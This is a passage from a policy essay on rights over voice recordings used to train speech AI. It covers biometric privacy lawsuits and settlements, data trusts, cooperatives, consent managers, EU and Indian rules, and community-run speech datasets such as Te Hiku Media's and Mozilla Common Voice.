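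The defendants reply that the plaintiffs haven't shown any use of their recordings. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit* (2026) quotes Apple's lawyers as writing that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet". In late July, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the cases against them, as MediaPost reported in *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). By August the nine cases were before seven judges, and Apple had asked for a single judge to take them all.

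Even with proof of use, the plaintiffs would have to address whether a speech model contains voiceprints if its developer trained it on thousands of hours of audio without trying to identify the speakers. Meisel reported that experts expect the cases to depend on whether the voiceprints can identify anyone.

### Two rulings on Meta and voiceprints

Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) over her audio calls and dictated messages on Messenger. Meta replied that it held only voice recordings and had never used them to identify her. In May 2026 a California judge, Susan Illston, refused to end the case before trial. She wrote that "BIPA applies if it could", meaning if Meta was able to identify Delgado from her voice data.

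Delgado produced evidence that Meta has systems that can link recordings to users, and Illston left it for trial whether they could identify Delgado. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires a formal enrolment like Amazon's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*. But she declined to define exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint. Her reasoning could bring many ordinary recordings under BIPA, because a company that stores speech under a customer's account already knows, more or less, who is talking. It would help the Chicago plaintiffs less, unless they can show that the developers' systems can connect a voice with a name.

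Four months later, another judge in the same district dismissed a similar complaint. Nicholas Robinson, a Californian who had made a call on Messenger, accused Meta of taking his voiceprint in breach of the state's anti-hacking law. Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 15 September that Robinson had consented by accepting Meta's terms of service, as MediaPost reported in *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026).

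The rulings are compatible because the two laws treat consent differently. An anti-hacking law prohibits taking data without permission, and a general agreement can supply that permission. But BIPA requires a specific notice and a release. Earlier in *Wilcosky*, Amazon pointed out that Alexa buyers had agreed to documents disclosing that it would record their voices. Maatman and Zmick report in *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed* that the judge refused to dismiss the case in 2023 and read the notice requirement strictly.

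So a right that people can give up by accepting standard terms does little to limit the company control described in the previous section. Under Meta's terms, California law governs disputes, but in another BIPA case, *Hartman v. Meta*, a federal court in Illinois applied Illinois law despite that clause, according to DLA Piper.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

People who objected to accidental recordings have had more success getting paid. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to a $95 million settlement with US Siri users, who sued after the whistleblower's 2019 disclosures. The settlement covered devices owned between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Claimants could receive up to $20 per device for at most five devices, and had to swear that Siri had activated by mistake during a conversation they meant to keep private. Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted Siri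 recordings from before October 2019.

Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar complaints about its Assistant, also without admitting fault. Claims were due in late August 2026, when the settlement was still a proposal, as Weaver reported in *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* (2026). Amazon faces a comparable class action, *Garner v. Amazon*, in which customers accuse it of recording private conversations and using them for its own purposes.

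These payments are weak evidence that individuals can control AI training. They compensate people mainly for recordings the devices should never have made, and a settlement leaves no ruling for later claimants to rely on. Apple had changed its defaults in 2019, long before it agreed to pay, so the leaks seem to have done more than the litigation to change its conduct.

### Several people in one recording

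Determann's point about shared data applies to every kind of right. If a recording captures a family dinner, it is unclear whose wishes should count. Some critics conclude that data are a relation between people and so can't belong to any one of them.

The problem is much smaller for a right to refuse than for a right to sell. If one guest at the dinner objects to training and the company drops the recording, the others lose almost nothing, so a rule that any speaker can refuse would work fairly well. Some courts already allow claims over the other speakers' consent. A suit before a California judge alleges that Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings, failed to get every participant's consent. In August 2026 the judge dismissed some of the claims but let those about eavesdropping and the collection of biometric voice data go ahead, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed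 In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Access is harder, because each speaker's copy of the dinner recording also contains what the others said. The GDPR limits access where it would harm other people's rights, but companies make mistakes. The magazine *c't* reported that in 2018 Amazon answered a German customer's request for his data by sending him about 1,700 recordings of a stranger. Its journalists identified the stranger from what he had said.

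Guests also have trouble exercising any right. To find every recording of someone without an account, a company would have to compare their voice with everything it has stored, which means making a voiceprint of them and of everyone else. Short retention periods and strict limits on accidental recordings protect guests better than a right they would have to exercise themselves.

### Consent that nobody reads

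Rights of this kind assume that people will use them sensibly. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need more than 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Jason Stebbins, one of the *Wilcosky* plaintiffs, said he hadn't known that the blue words "conditions of use" were a link. He also testified that he would never have asked to teach Alexa his voice. Amazon's lawyers then presented him with a recording of him asking to do so, and he admitted saying it. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that he had only done what Alexa prompted every customer to do.

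On the other side, Amazon has a survey by one of its experts in which about 87% of participants understood from its disclosures that it collected a biometric voiceprint. The plaintiffs objected that the survey measured what individuals understood, when the legal test is what a reasonable person would understand. People answering a survey also probably read a screen more carefully than people setting up a speaker. But if the survey is roughly right, adding the word "voiceprint" would inform only a minority of customers and might not change what many of them do.

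Some rights protect people even if they never read the terms or change the settings. Examples are a rule that training stays off until the user turns it on, a limit on how long companies keep recordings, and BIPA's ban on selling voiceprints. Users could also delegate their choices to an organisation. But a right of individual control can't do much for someone who clicks "agree" to get rid of the screen, except let them withdraw later.

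### What one person's recordings are worth

The labour argument is weakened by how little each person would earn. If Google divided Apple's reported payment of $1 billion a year for Gemini among 500 million people, roughly the number who used Google Assistant each month in 2020, each would get $2 a year. Lanier has suggested that a family of four might one day earn $20,000 a year from its data, but that depends on AI taking over a large part of the economy and on people bargaining together. One person who threatens to withhold recordings of requests for timers and weather forecasts has no bargaining power.

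Payment does make sense for professional voices. A narrator's recordings are long, clean and expressive, and a synthetic voice trained on them may compete with the narrator for work. Narrators can arrange payment through ordinary licensing contracts.

For everyone else, the case for rights has to rest on privacy, which doesn't depend on market value. A recording of a conversation about a miscarriage can matter a great deal to the person recorded, even though it is worth almost nothing to a developer. Fixed damages don't depend on the data's market value either. In 2023 the grocer Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle a claim by 330 warehouse workers over voiceprints it had allegedly used to check their identities. That was about $900 a worker before legal fees, far more than any developer would have paid for samples of their speech.

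### Proving that a company used a recording

Apple's reply to the podcasters suggests that any right to forbid training would be hard to enforce. Speakers, unlike the companies, don't know what went into the models. A person who can't show that a model learned from her voice can't enforce her refusal, and the companies have little reason to give her the evidence.

Assistant users can prove more easily than podcasters that a company trained on their recordings. Amazon's and Google's terms disclose that the companies train on certain data unless the user changes a setting, so a customer who left the setting on needs little further proof. Amazon's enrolment records gave the *Wilcosky* plaintiffs similar evidence. Proof is harder when a customer has opted out but suspects that the company trained on her recordings anyway.

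Lawmakers could reduce what a speaker has to prove. Illston's reading of BIPA does this for voiceprints, since Delgado needs to prove only that Meta could identify her, not that it did. A law could likewise require developers to keep records of their training data, and let courts presume use when a company can't produce them. Without such a rule, plaintiffs have to get past a motion to dismiss so that a judge can order the company to hand over its records, or rely on technical tests of the model.

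## The case for data trusts and other intermediaries

Supporters of data intermediaries agree that people should have rights over their recordings, but doubt that individuals can do much with those rights on their own. Legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019) that people pool their data rights in a trust. Its trustees would have a legal duty to use those rights in the members' interest.

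### Time, knowledge and bargaining power

Delacroix and Lawrence start by observing that each disclosure seems to matter little. A request for a recipe reveals almost nothing, but years of requests add up to a detailed picture of a household. Companies can use that picture in many small decisions, each too minor to justify a lawsuit. To keep control, a person would have to follow what dozens of companies do with her data, including data brokers she has never dealt with. If she dislikes a company's terms, her only choices are to accept them or give up the service.

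An intermediary can do work once on behalf of many people. If Amazon's terms take two hours to read, 50,000 customers would need 100,000 hours to each read them, while one lawyer acting for all of them would need two. An intermediary can also employ people who know what to ask for. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a 2018 study by René Mahieu and two colleagues, who analysed organisations' replies to requests for personal data. Some large organisations said they had never received such a request, although people had had the right to make one for more than 15 years. Many replies were incomplete, and some organisations released data only when the person wrote again, which someone who sends hundreds of these requests learns to do.

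The claim about bargaining power is less certain. A company that ignores one customer's threat to withdraw her recordings may respond to the same threat from 50,000 customers, but only if it needs their recordings.

Delacroix and Lawrence also want trusts to make sharing easier. People with speech impairments, for example, might gladly give recordings to developers who would use them to improve speech recognition, if they trusted somebody to keep the recordings away from advertisers. An on/off setting in an app doesn't let them allow one use and refuse the other.

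### Four kinds of intermediary

English courts developed the trust in the Middle Ages, after landowners leaving on crusade transferred their estates to caretakers. When some crusaders returned, their caretakers disputed who owned the land, and the courts sided with the crusaders. In a data trust, members' data rights take the place of the land.

The main alternatives appear in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), produced by a group that included Delacroix and Lawrence. One is the data cooperative, which its members own and run. Members of the public in Barcelona founded one, Salus Coop, in 2017 to share health data with researchers. Its licence, which citizens helped write, allows only non-commercial health research and lets any member cancel access at any time.

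A contractual intermediary is a company or charity that agrees by contract to handle data in certain ways. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks this suits organisations that share data with each other better than it suits individuals, because each party has to negotiate and enforce its own terms. A consent manager only collects companies' requests in one place and passes on the person's answers, which saves her some time but leaves every decision to her.

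| | Who decides | Duty to members | Who owns or holds what | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty, which a court can enforce | Trustees hold members' rights or the benefit of them, and sometimes copies of the data | Under the trust's terms, which should make switching easy |
| Data cooperative | Members, usually with one vote each, or a board they elect | Depends on its legal form; the board serves members as a group | Members own the organisation jointly and contribute their data | By resigning and withdrawing their data |
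| Contractual intermediary | Whoever the contract names | Whatever the contract promises | Its owners own the business; the contract divides rights over data | By giving notice under the contract |
| Consent manager | The individual, one request at a time | Set by law or contract; fiduciary in India | The individual keeps her rights; the manager keeps a record of her choices | By closing the account or changing manager |

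The categories overlap. A trust's terms could require its trustees to consult members so often that the trust worked much like a cooperative, as Delacroix and Lawrence point out, but the trustees would still owe the stricter duty.

### What loyalty requires

That stricter duty is the main reason to prefer a trust. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, describes a fiduciary duty as the highest obligation one party can owe another in law, and gives a lawyer's duty to a client as an example. An ordinary duty of care requires only reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A company could meet it by storing recordings securely, and still use them for its own benefit. Trustees must put the members first. They can draw a fee but can't otherwise profit from the trust, so a trustee with shares in a speech company would risk breaching her duty if she approved a licence to that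 company, even on fair terms.

The duty also makes trustees easier to sue. Once a member brings a claim, the trustees have to show that they acted loyally, whereas customers suing Amazon normally have to prove their own case. A court can also intervene on the members' behalf.

Few people have tried this in practice, though British choirs have set up a data trust for recordings of their singing. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international policy body, drew on a review of projects trying to do the work of data trusts. These projects typically performed four or five of a data trust's six core functions, but they fell clearly short of the theory on the role of trustees. Most of the evidence about existing intermediaries therefore concerns organisations without the trustee role that Delacroix and Lawrence consider essential.

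### Whether a trust can hold data rights

Some lawyers doubt that a data trust can legally be a trust. In a 2019 legal report on three pilots for the ODI, Queen Mary University of London and two law firms concluded that data can't be property in the sense that trust law requires (ODI, *Data trusts*).

Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights, which need not amount to ownership of a thing. Trustees of a bank account, for example, hold a right to payment from the bank. English courts went further in a dispute between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, accepting a trust over contracts that could not lawfully be transferred. But a Canadian court refused to treat a licence to practise dentistry this way because it was too closely tied to the dentist.

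This reply seems right for the contracts and licence fees that a data trust would handle. A person's right to a copy of their recordings is a harder case. A representative can request the copy, but the right exists to protect that particular person, who can't sell it.

Data protection law may also prevent people from handing their data rights to a trustee. The GDPR expressly lets people appoint certain non-profit organisations to complain to regulators or go to court for them, but it doesn't expressly let them delegate their rights of access, portability and erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded in 2019 that delegating these rights to a trustee would require new legislation. A year later, the European Commission's draft of the Data Governance Act seemed to rule this out by stating that people could not confer or delegate the rights to a data cooperative. The final Act has softer wording,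 which says that the rights are personal and that people can't waive them.

The objection is weaker than it seems, because people can let someone else exercise a right without giving it away. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a representative may request access to a person's data on their behalf. The Ada Lovelace Institute also describes a workaround suggested by Ben McFarlane, a scholar of trust law. The member keeps the right but declares that she holds it for the benefit of the data trustee, who must use that benefit as the trust's terms require.

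Neither route lets a member bind herself permanently, because the GDPR allows her to withdraw consent at any time, whatever she has signed. Trustees therefore act more like representatives of their members than managers of property, and they cannot guarantee a developer that a member's recordings will stay available.

### A trust for 50,000 speaker owners

Suppose 50,000 owners of Amazon Echo speakers in Ireland want a say in which AI models are trained on their recordings. Ireland is a convenient example because it has both English-style trust law and the GDPR.

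The owners sign a deed that names the trustees and states the trust's purposes, and each authorises the trustees to make requests and objections in her name. The trustees' powers come from trust law and the ordinary law on acting for someone else, but the trustees have no authority from anyone else whose voice the speakers picked up. Delacroix and Lawrence would make trustees check that members' data are theirs to give and not just something a member's device has captured, but most people who keep a speaker in the kitchen couldn't truthfully promise that.

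Next, the trustees ask Amazon for the recordings, using the GDPR's rights of access and portability. If each member has about 840 stored items, roughly the median among the Google users whom Sharma and Mondal studied, the request covers some 42 million items. Amazon may check the identity of anyone it has reasonable doubts about, and it can take up to three months instead of one if the requests are complex or numerous. Delacroix and Lawrence think trusts would eventually need automated answers within milliseconds, which the GDPR doesn't require. The trustees could avoid these delays by leaving the recordings with Amazon and managing only the permissions. That would also be safer, but they would have no recordings to license to anyone else.

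The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, should give the trustees a log of when a voice command turned off a lamp, but perhaps not the recording of the command. The Act lets the user of a connected product, or someone acting for the user, have the product's data sent to another organisation, in real time where feasible. It covers voice assistants only for data about their interaction with a connected product, so a request to turn off the lamp should qualify, but a question about a recipe probably doesn't. The Act's introductory text also excludes content that people record or play, including audio, but doesn't settle whether a spoken command counts as content. If the recording included a guest, Amazon would also need a legal basis under the GDPR for releasing it.

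The trustees now decide what Amazon may train on members' recordings. They might allow speech recognition, forbid speech synthesis and require deletion after two years. To put pressure on Amazon, they can withdraw members' consent or object on their behalf. But Amazon has no duty to negotiate, and it can honour all 50,000 objections and carry on with everyone else's recordings. US labour law makes employers bargain in good faith with a recognised union, but the GDPR has no equivalent for a data trust.

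A small developer that wants its software to recognise Irish accents better is more willing to negotiate, and offers €1 million for a year's use of the recordings. The licence is an ordinary contract, so the trustees can include almost any condition the developer will accept. Getting members' consent is harder. Delacroix and Lawrence hoped that trustees could negotiate consent collectively, but the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, so members would probably have to approve this developer and this purpose themselves, even if the trustees had already reviewed all the terms.

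The contract also binds only the developer, so if the developer passed the recordings to a second company, the trustees couldn't sue that company for breach of contract. They might have a claim against it under the EU's database right, which protects those who invest substantially in assembling a collection of data. Members would also keep their own GDPR rights against the second company.

The trustees' contract with the developer lets them inspect its training records. They have no such contract with Amazon, so they can only ask it questions or complain to the Irish regulator. They might not even be able to complain on members' behalf, because the GDPR reserves that power for non-profit bodies with public-interest aims, and this trust distributes money.

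If staff, security and inspections cost €400,000, the remaining €600,000 gives each member €12 and the guests nothing. Trust law works best when distributing this money, because money is certainly property and trustees have to account for all of it. The deed still has to specify whether a member who made 5,000 requests gets more than one who made 50.

A year later one member leaves. The trustees delete her recordings and tell the developer to do the same, relying on the licence and the right to erasure. The developer keeps the model it has already trained unless the licence provides otherwise. Her husband, who is still a member, may want to keep sharing recordings in which they both speak. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that household devices make it hard to work out what a departing member is owed, and leave each trust to choose its own rule.

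### Agents in California and consent managers in India

California's consumer privacy law explicitly lets people appoint an "authorised agent" to request their data from a company, have it deleted, or opt out of its sale on their behalf. For access and deletion requests, the company can demand proof of signed permission and ask the customer to confirm her identity, unless the agent holds a power of attorney. A Californian version of the 50,000-member trust would therefore have a clearer right to make its requests than the Irish one.

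An organisation acting as its members' authorised agent could demand less under the Californian law, which gives people no general right to stop a company training on recordings it collected itself. The organisation could use a member's information only to carry out her requests, verify them or prevent fraud, so it would need a separate agreement with each member to license the recordings to a developer.

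India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 created a new kind of regulated company, the consent manager, through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. Consent managers must register with the country's Data Protection Board. The government's rules of November 2025 require them to act in a fiduciary capacity, avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and pass data along in a form they can't read. The rules scheduled this part of the system to start in November 2026.

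An Indian Alexa customer could use a consent manager to see every consent she had given and withdraw any of them without searching through Amazon's settings. But the manager's duty to her is mainly to relay her decisions faithfully. It doesn't decide which developers should get her recordings or negotiate better terms for her. It helps with the shortage of time that Delacroix and Lawrence identified, but does little about the other difficulties they described.

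### Europe's neutrality rules

The EU has concentrated on making intermediaries trustworthy. Its Data Governance Act has applied since September 2023. The Council of the EU (2026) summarises the Act as covering the reuse of protected public-sector data, services that connect people or companies with those who want their data, and "data altruism" organisations, which handle data that people donate.

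A service that connects people with data users must notify a national authority and operate through a separate legal entity. It can use the data only to make it available to others, so the Irish trust could not train its own speech model on members' recordings. It can't make its prices depend on whether customers buy its other services. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interest. This is close to a fiduciary duty, and it applies even in countries without trust law.

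In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would move the Data Governance Act's provisions into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Voluntary registration would replace compulsory notification for intermediaries, but only those that registered could call themselves recognised in the EU and use the official logo. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that some businesses had found the compulsory system too rigid.

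European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could come to mean little, because the proposal loosens the link between registration and enforceable obligations. In a longer position paper, EDRi (2026) argues that the whole package shifts power to the companies that hold data, partly because device makers would have more grounds for refusing access. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they could more easily refuse when disclosure might expose trade secrets to entities connected with countries that protect such secrets poorly. That could matter to a trust that wanted to license data to a developer outside Europe.

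Compulsory registration protects ordinary smart speaker owners much better than voluntary registration, although lighter rules might help a few small intermediaries to start. The companies most likely to skip voluntary registration are those with something to gain from the data, and ordinary owners are unlikely to notice a missing logo.

The proposal was not yet law in late October 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that two committees of the European Parliament had added new rules on intermediaries to their joint draft in June. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next stage was negotiation between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported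 that the Council wanted to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training. Streamlining those rules could matter more to a data trust than any rule about intermediaries, because withholding consent gives trustees less leverage if companies can more easily train without it.

### Conflicts of interest

An intermediary funded by licence fees has a financial reason to approve licences. If the Irish trustees took 10% of the income, they would earn €100,000 by accepting the developer's offer and nothing by turning it down. A fixed salary would remove the direct incentive, but the trust would still need money to pay it. The Ada Lovelace Institute worries that a trust that sells access to data will put its own survival ahead of correcting the imbalance of power it was meant to address. The EU's neutrality rules don't prevent this, because they restrict what an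 intermediary does with the data but still allow it to depend on selling access.

Another proposal would place the duty on technology companies instead of an intermediary. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin argues for treating them as "information fiduciaries", with obligations of loyalty narrow enough to let them keep making money from data. Delacroix and Lawrence consider this unworkable because a company has to make the most of its customers' data for its shareholders. They argue that it can't also give customers undivided loyalty, any more than a doctor can while taking commission on the drugs she prescribes. They are right about undivided loyalty, but a narrower duty could still forbid particular abuses, and it would also protect people who never join a trust or other intermediary.

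Members also have conflicts with each other. If the 50,000 owners had formed a cooperative and 60% voted to allow speech synthesis, the other 20,000 would have to accept it or leave. Trustees have to be impartial between members, but that duty doesn't settle how to weigh one person's €12 against another's dislike of voice cloning. Delacroix and Lawrence would let people choose between trusts with different aims, so those who want income and those who want privacy wouldn't have to share one.

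### New gatekeepers

This solution creates a problem, because a trust needs to be large to bargain, but people need several trusts to choose from. Amazon could do without any one of ten trusts with 5,000 members each, while the members of a single trust that included everybody would have nowhere else to go. Delacroix and Lawrence expect successful trusts to gain influence as they grow, and the Ada Lovelace Institute admits it isn't clear how enough competition between trusts would emerge.

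Companies such as Google would also remain gatekeepers. The Good Data, a British cooperative, collected and sold its members' browsing data through software that Google then rejected from its Chrome Web Store. The cooperative couldn't afford to build another platform and dissolved, though it also admitted it had failed to attract enough members. An intermediary for voice data would similarly depend on Amazon or Apple letting its software work with their assistants.

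A large intermediary might also be taken over. In 2020 the board of Mountain Equipment Co-op, a Canadian outdoor retailer with five million members, sold the business to an American private equity company after years of losses, although some members tried to block the sale. If something similar happened to a voice-data cooperative, the buyer might acquire millions of recordings from people's homes. The founders could restrict any sale in the cooperative's rules, but it would be safer for the cooperative to manage only the permissions and leave the recordings where they are, because a buyer would then acquire much less.

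Easy exit is the other safeguard. If members can move their permissions to another trust in minutes, a careless or greedy trust loses its bargaining power. Leaving becomes harder as the intermediary takes on more work. Subirana and Levinson's proposed organisations would decide both which models a person deals with and what her recordings can train. Someone who left one might have to set up her assistant again.

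## The case for control by communities or the public

A data trust must act in the interests of the people who join it. But a speech model trained on its members' recordings also processes the speech of people who never joined, and how well it recognises their speech depends partly on how much they sound like the members. People who want communities or public bodies to control voice data argue that everyone affected should have a say.

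### How one person's recordings affect other people

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen makes the fullest version of this argument in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes between a person's "vertical" relationship with the company that collects their data and their "horizontal" relationship with everyone who shares some feature with them. The horizontal relationship arises because the company uses the person's data to draw conclusions about those other people too. Consent, deletion and payment regulate only the vertical relationship.

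In her main example, a former gang member called Adam posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos because he hopes to help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses the pictures to train recognition software, and the police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to all this and approves of the result, so a law based on his consent would not be violated, even though Ben had no part in the transaction. If the authorities had photographed Adam in prison against his will, his right to refuse would probably have protected both men, but only because they wanted the same thing.

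Since 2017, Germany's migration office has used software that estimates where asylum seekers come from by analysing their dialect. The software learned those dialects from other people's recordings. An applicant can't protect herself by keeping her own recordings out of the training data, because anyone who speaks her dialect could have supplied the examples.

Viljoen argues that companies want data largely because it lets them draw conclusions about other people, so she doesn't regard such effects as accidental, like pollution from a factory. She also criticises private data trusts because they generally pool the rights of the people who supply data and ignore those on whom companies later use it. If the Irish speaker owners in the previous section licensed their recordings to a firm that identifies accents, the trustees would owe nothing to other people with the same accents.

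Viljoen would instead judge data collection by who decides its purpose. Suppose a company records how much water every household in a dry region uses and sells what it learns to advertisers and insurers. The public water authority then collects the same data to share out water fairly in a drought. Rules based on consent treat the two alike. Viljoen thinks the authority's collection can be legitimate even if compulsory, provided residents have a real and equal say in its purpose.

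She would still leave individuals some rights, including rights over unique biometric identifiers used to identify people or verify who they are. On her theory, speakers would keep control of their voiceprints, while a community or public body could set the terms for training speech recognition. This division is sensible because a voiceprint singles out one person, while a speech recogniser has to work for everybody.

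### Unequal errors between groups of speakers

Speech recognition's mistakes are the best evidence that it affects whole groups. Researchers usually measure these mistakes with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

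When the researchers compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the systems still made about twice as many errors on the Black speakers. Vocabulary therefore didn't explain the gap, which suggested that the systems had been trained on too few recordings of Black Americans speaking.

Companies have since replaced those systems, so the 2020 figures don't describe today's assistants, but later tests have still found differences. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and other colleagues found that OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper invented whole phrases in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke, and in 1.2% of recordings of people without it.

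The differences between languages are much larger. In November 2025 Meta released a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that the system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 95% of the languages with at least ten hours of training audio, but in only 36% of those with less. CLEAR Global's *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* estimates that around four billion people lack access to voice technology because there isn't enough data in their languages. ICTworks' *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026) also attributes the problems with voice services in low- and middle-income countries to this lack of data.

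Meta's results suggest that a fairly small pool of recordings can help a great deal, although the amount of audio doesn't explain everything, since languages with few recordings may also lack a standard spelling. Ten hours is 7,200 clips of five seconds each, which 100 people could supply by recording 72 clips apiece. A useful collection needs many speakers, because a model trained on ten hours from one person would learn that person's voice and habits.

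These figures support pooling recordings, but they don't show who should control the pool. Amazon could use them to defend collecting recordings from everyone by default. The case for community control also depends on whether communities can build such collections themselves.

### Te Hiku Media's Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five Māori tribes, or iwi, and has broadcast since 1990. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of its archive, including interviews with elders who grew up speaking Māori. Transcribing the recordings by hand was slow and expensive, according to the Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*, so the station decided to build software to do it.

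It had reason not to wait for a technology company. In 2017 a campaign by Google, Vodafone and New Zealand's Māori language commission gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app to teach people to pronounce them. Google then told its partners that its voice platform couldn't recognise Māori, according to Waatea News' *Māori beat Google at machine learning* (2022).

In 2018 Te Hiku asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud. About 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours in ten days, as Karen Hao reported in *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). The station used the recordings to build an automatic transcription tool, and later produced a synthetic Māori voice.

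Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that technology companies then tried to buy rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, who runs the station, pointed out that the authorities had once beaten Māori children for speaking their language. "Now they want to sell our language back to us as a service," he said.

Te Hiku Media wrote its own licence, based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship. Its paper *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes the station as the data's caretaker, not its owner. Under the licence, any benefit from the data must return to its source. Te Hiku doesn't release its Māori data openly, and it decides requests for access according to Māori custom. The licence also covers software, including two apps and the programming interface that processes users' speech, as Kukutai (2024) describes in *Science*.

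Other holders of Māori recordings have also set conditions. In an announcement involving Te Hiku, RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, listed terms for access to archive recordings. Nobody could make money from access or reuse the material beyond what had been agreed. The terms also called for a review of how well the transcription tools handled dialects and names that people no longer use, and an ordinary privacy right would not let a speaker ask for such a review.

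### Common Voice and the Mozilla Data Collective

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, began with the opposite policy. Volunteers for its Common Voice project read sentences aloud, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a legal tool that lets anyone use them for any purpose without paying or giving credit.

The collection had more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages by late 2025, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created* (2025). The announcement gives the number of contributors as more than a million in one place and 750,000 in another. Developers have used the recordings for medical translation and for a chatbot that helps women in the Democratic Republic of Congo understand their land rights.

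Common Voice also shows that volunteers can change which languages developers are able to serve. According to Mozilla Hacks, an older release contained 2,383 hours of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. It had less than a third as much Swahili, which has far more speakers.

Generative AI made some contributors less comfortable with open release. They began to ask who benefits when a few powerful companies absorb open data into models that outsiders can't inspect, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). Others remained happy with CC0. Mozilla responded with the Mozilla Data Collective, which launched in November 2025 and lets each dataset provider choose its own terms. A provider can share the data freely, allow only research or education, restrict use to certain countries, or charge. If it charges $1,000, the buyer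 pays $1,050 and the provider keeps $1,000.

By May 2026 the Collective was a separate British company with more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026). It had also begun letting providers approve or refuse each access request. It introduced paid licences on 30 July.

The Mozilla Data Collective makes community control much easier. Te Hiku had to write a licence and build its own platform, whereas a small archive can now choose terms on a website. But the resulting licence is between the provider and the person who downloads the data, so the speakers aren't parties to it. The Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) give speakers some protection by forbidding downloaders from trying to identify them. Beyond that, speakers have to rely on the provider to choose terms they would accept and to act if somebody breaks those terms.

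### Speech data projects in Africa

Several recent African projects are much larger than Te Hiku's, and outsiders pay for them. African Next Voices, with $2.2 million from the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Google funded WAXAL and released it in February 2026. The first release covered 21 languages, with about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech and a smaller set of studio recordings for speech synthesis. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and other African organisations collected the recordings.

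Google says that these partners own the data they collected. That is better than giving it to Google, but ownership gives them less control than it might seem to, because they and Google have released the recordings openly. Under the standard open licence, anyone who gives credit can train a commercial model on the recordings, and the owner can't withdraw that permission later. Google can use the data on the same terms as a student in Kampala, but it has far more computing power.

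Some African lawyers and researchers have tried to write licences whose terms depend on where the user is. Under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed at the University of Pretoria, people in developing countries can use data much as they could under an open licence, while users in richer countries have to offer something in return. Emmanuel Ngué Um, a Cameroonian academic quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, welcomes AI for African languages but asks for fair collaboration between the people who provide data and those who build services with it.

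### Open release or a restricted licence

Open release has a great practical advantage because a student or a small company can download the recordings and start work the same day, without asking permission. Common Voice has let many organisations build speech recognition for free, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice dataset*. A restricted licence needs someone to read requests, and it may discourage the small developers a community would like to help. If a community refuses too many requests, its members may have no assistant that understands them.

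Te Hiku replies that equal permission doesn't produce equal benefits. It notes in its licence that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to use open technology. A company with thousands of processors can turn the same recordings into a product within weeks and charge the people who made the recordings to use it. This is a good argument where a community can develop something useful itself, as Te Hiku did. It is weaker for a language whose speakers have recordings but no engineers, unless the licence brings in money or help.

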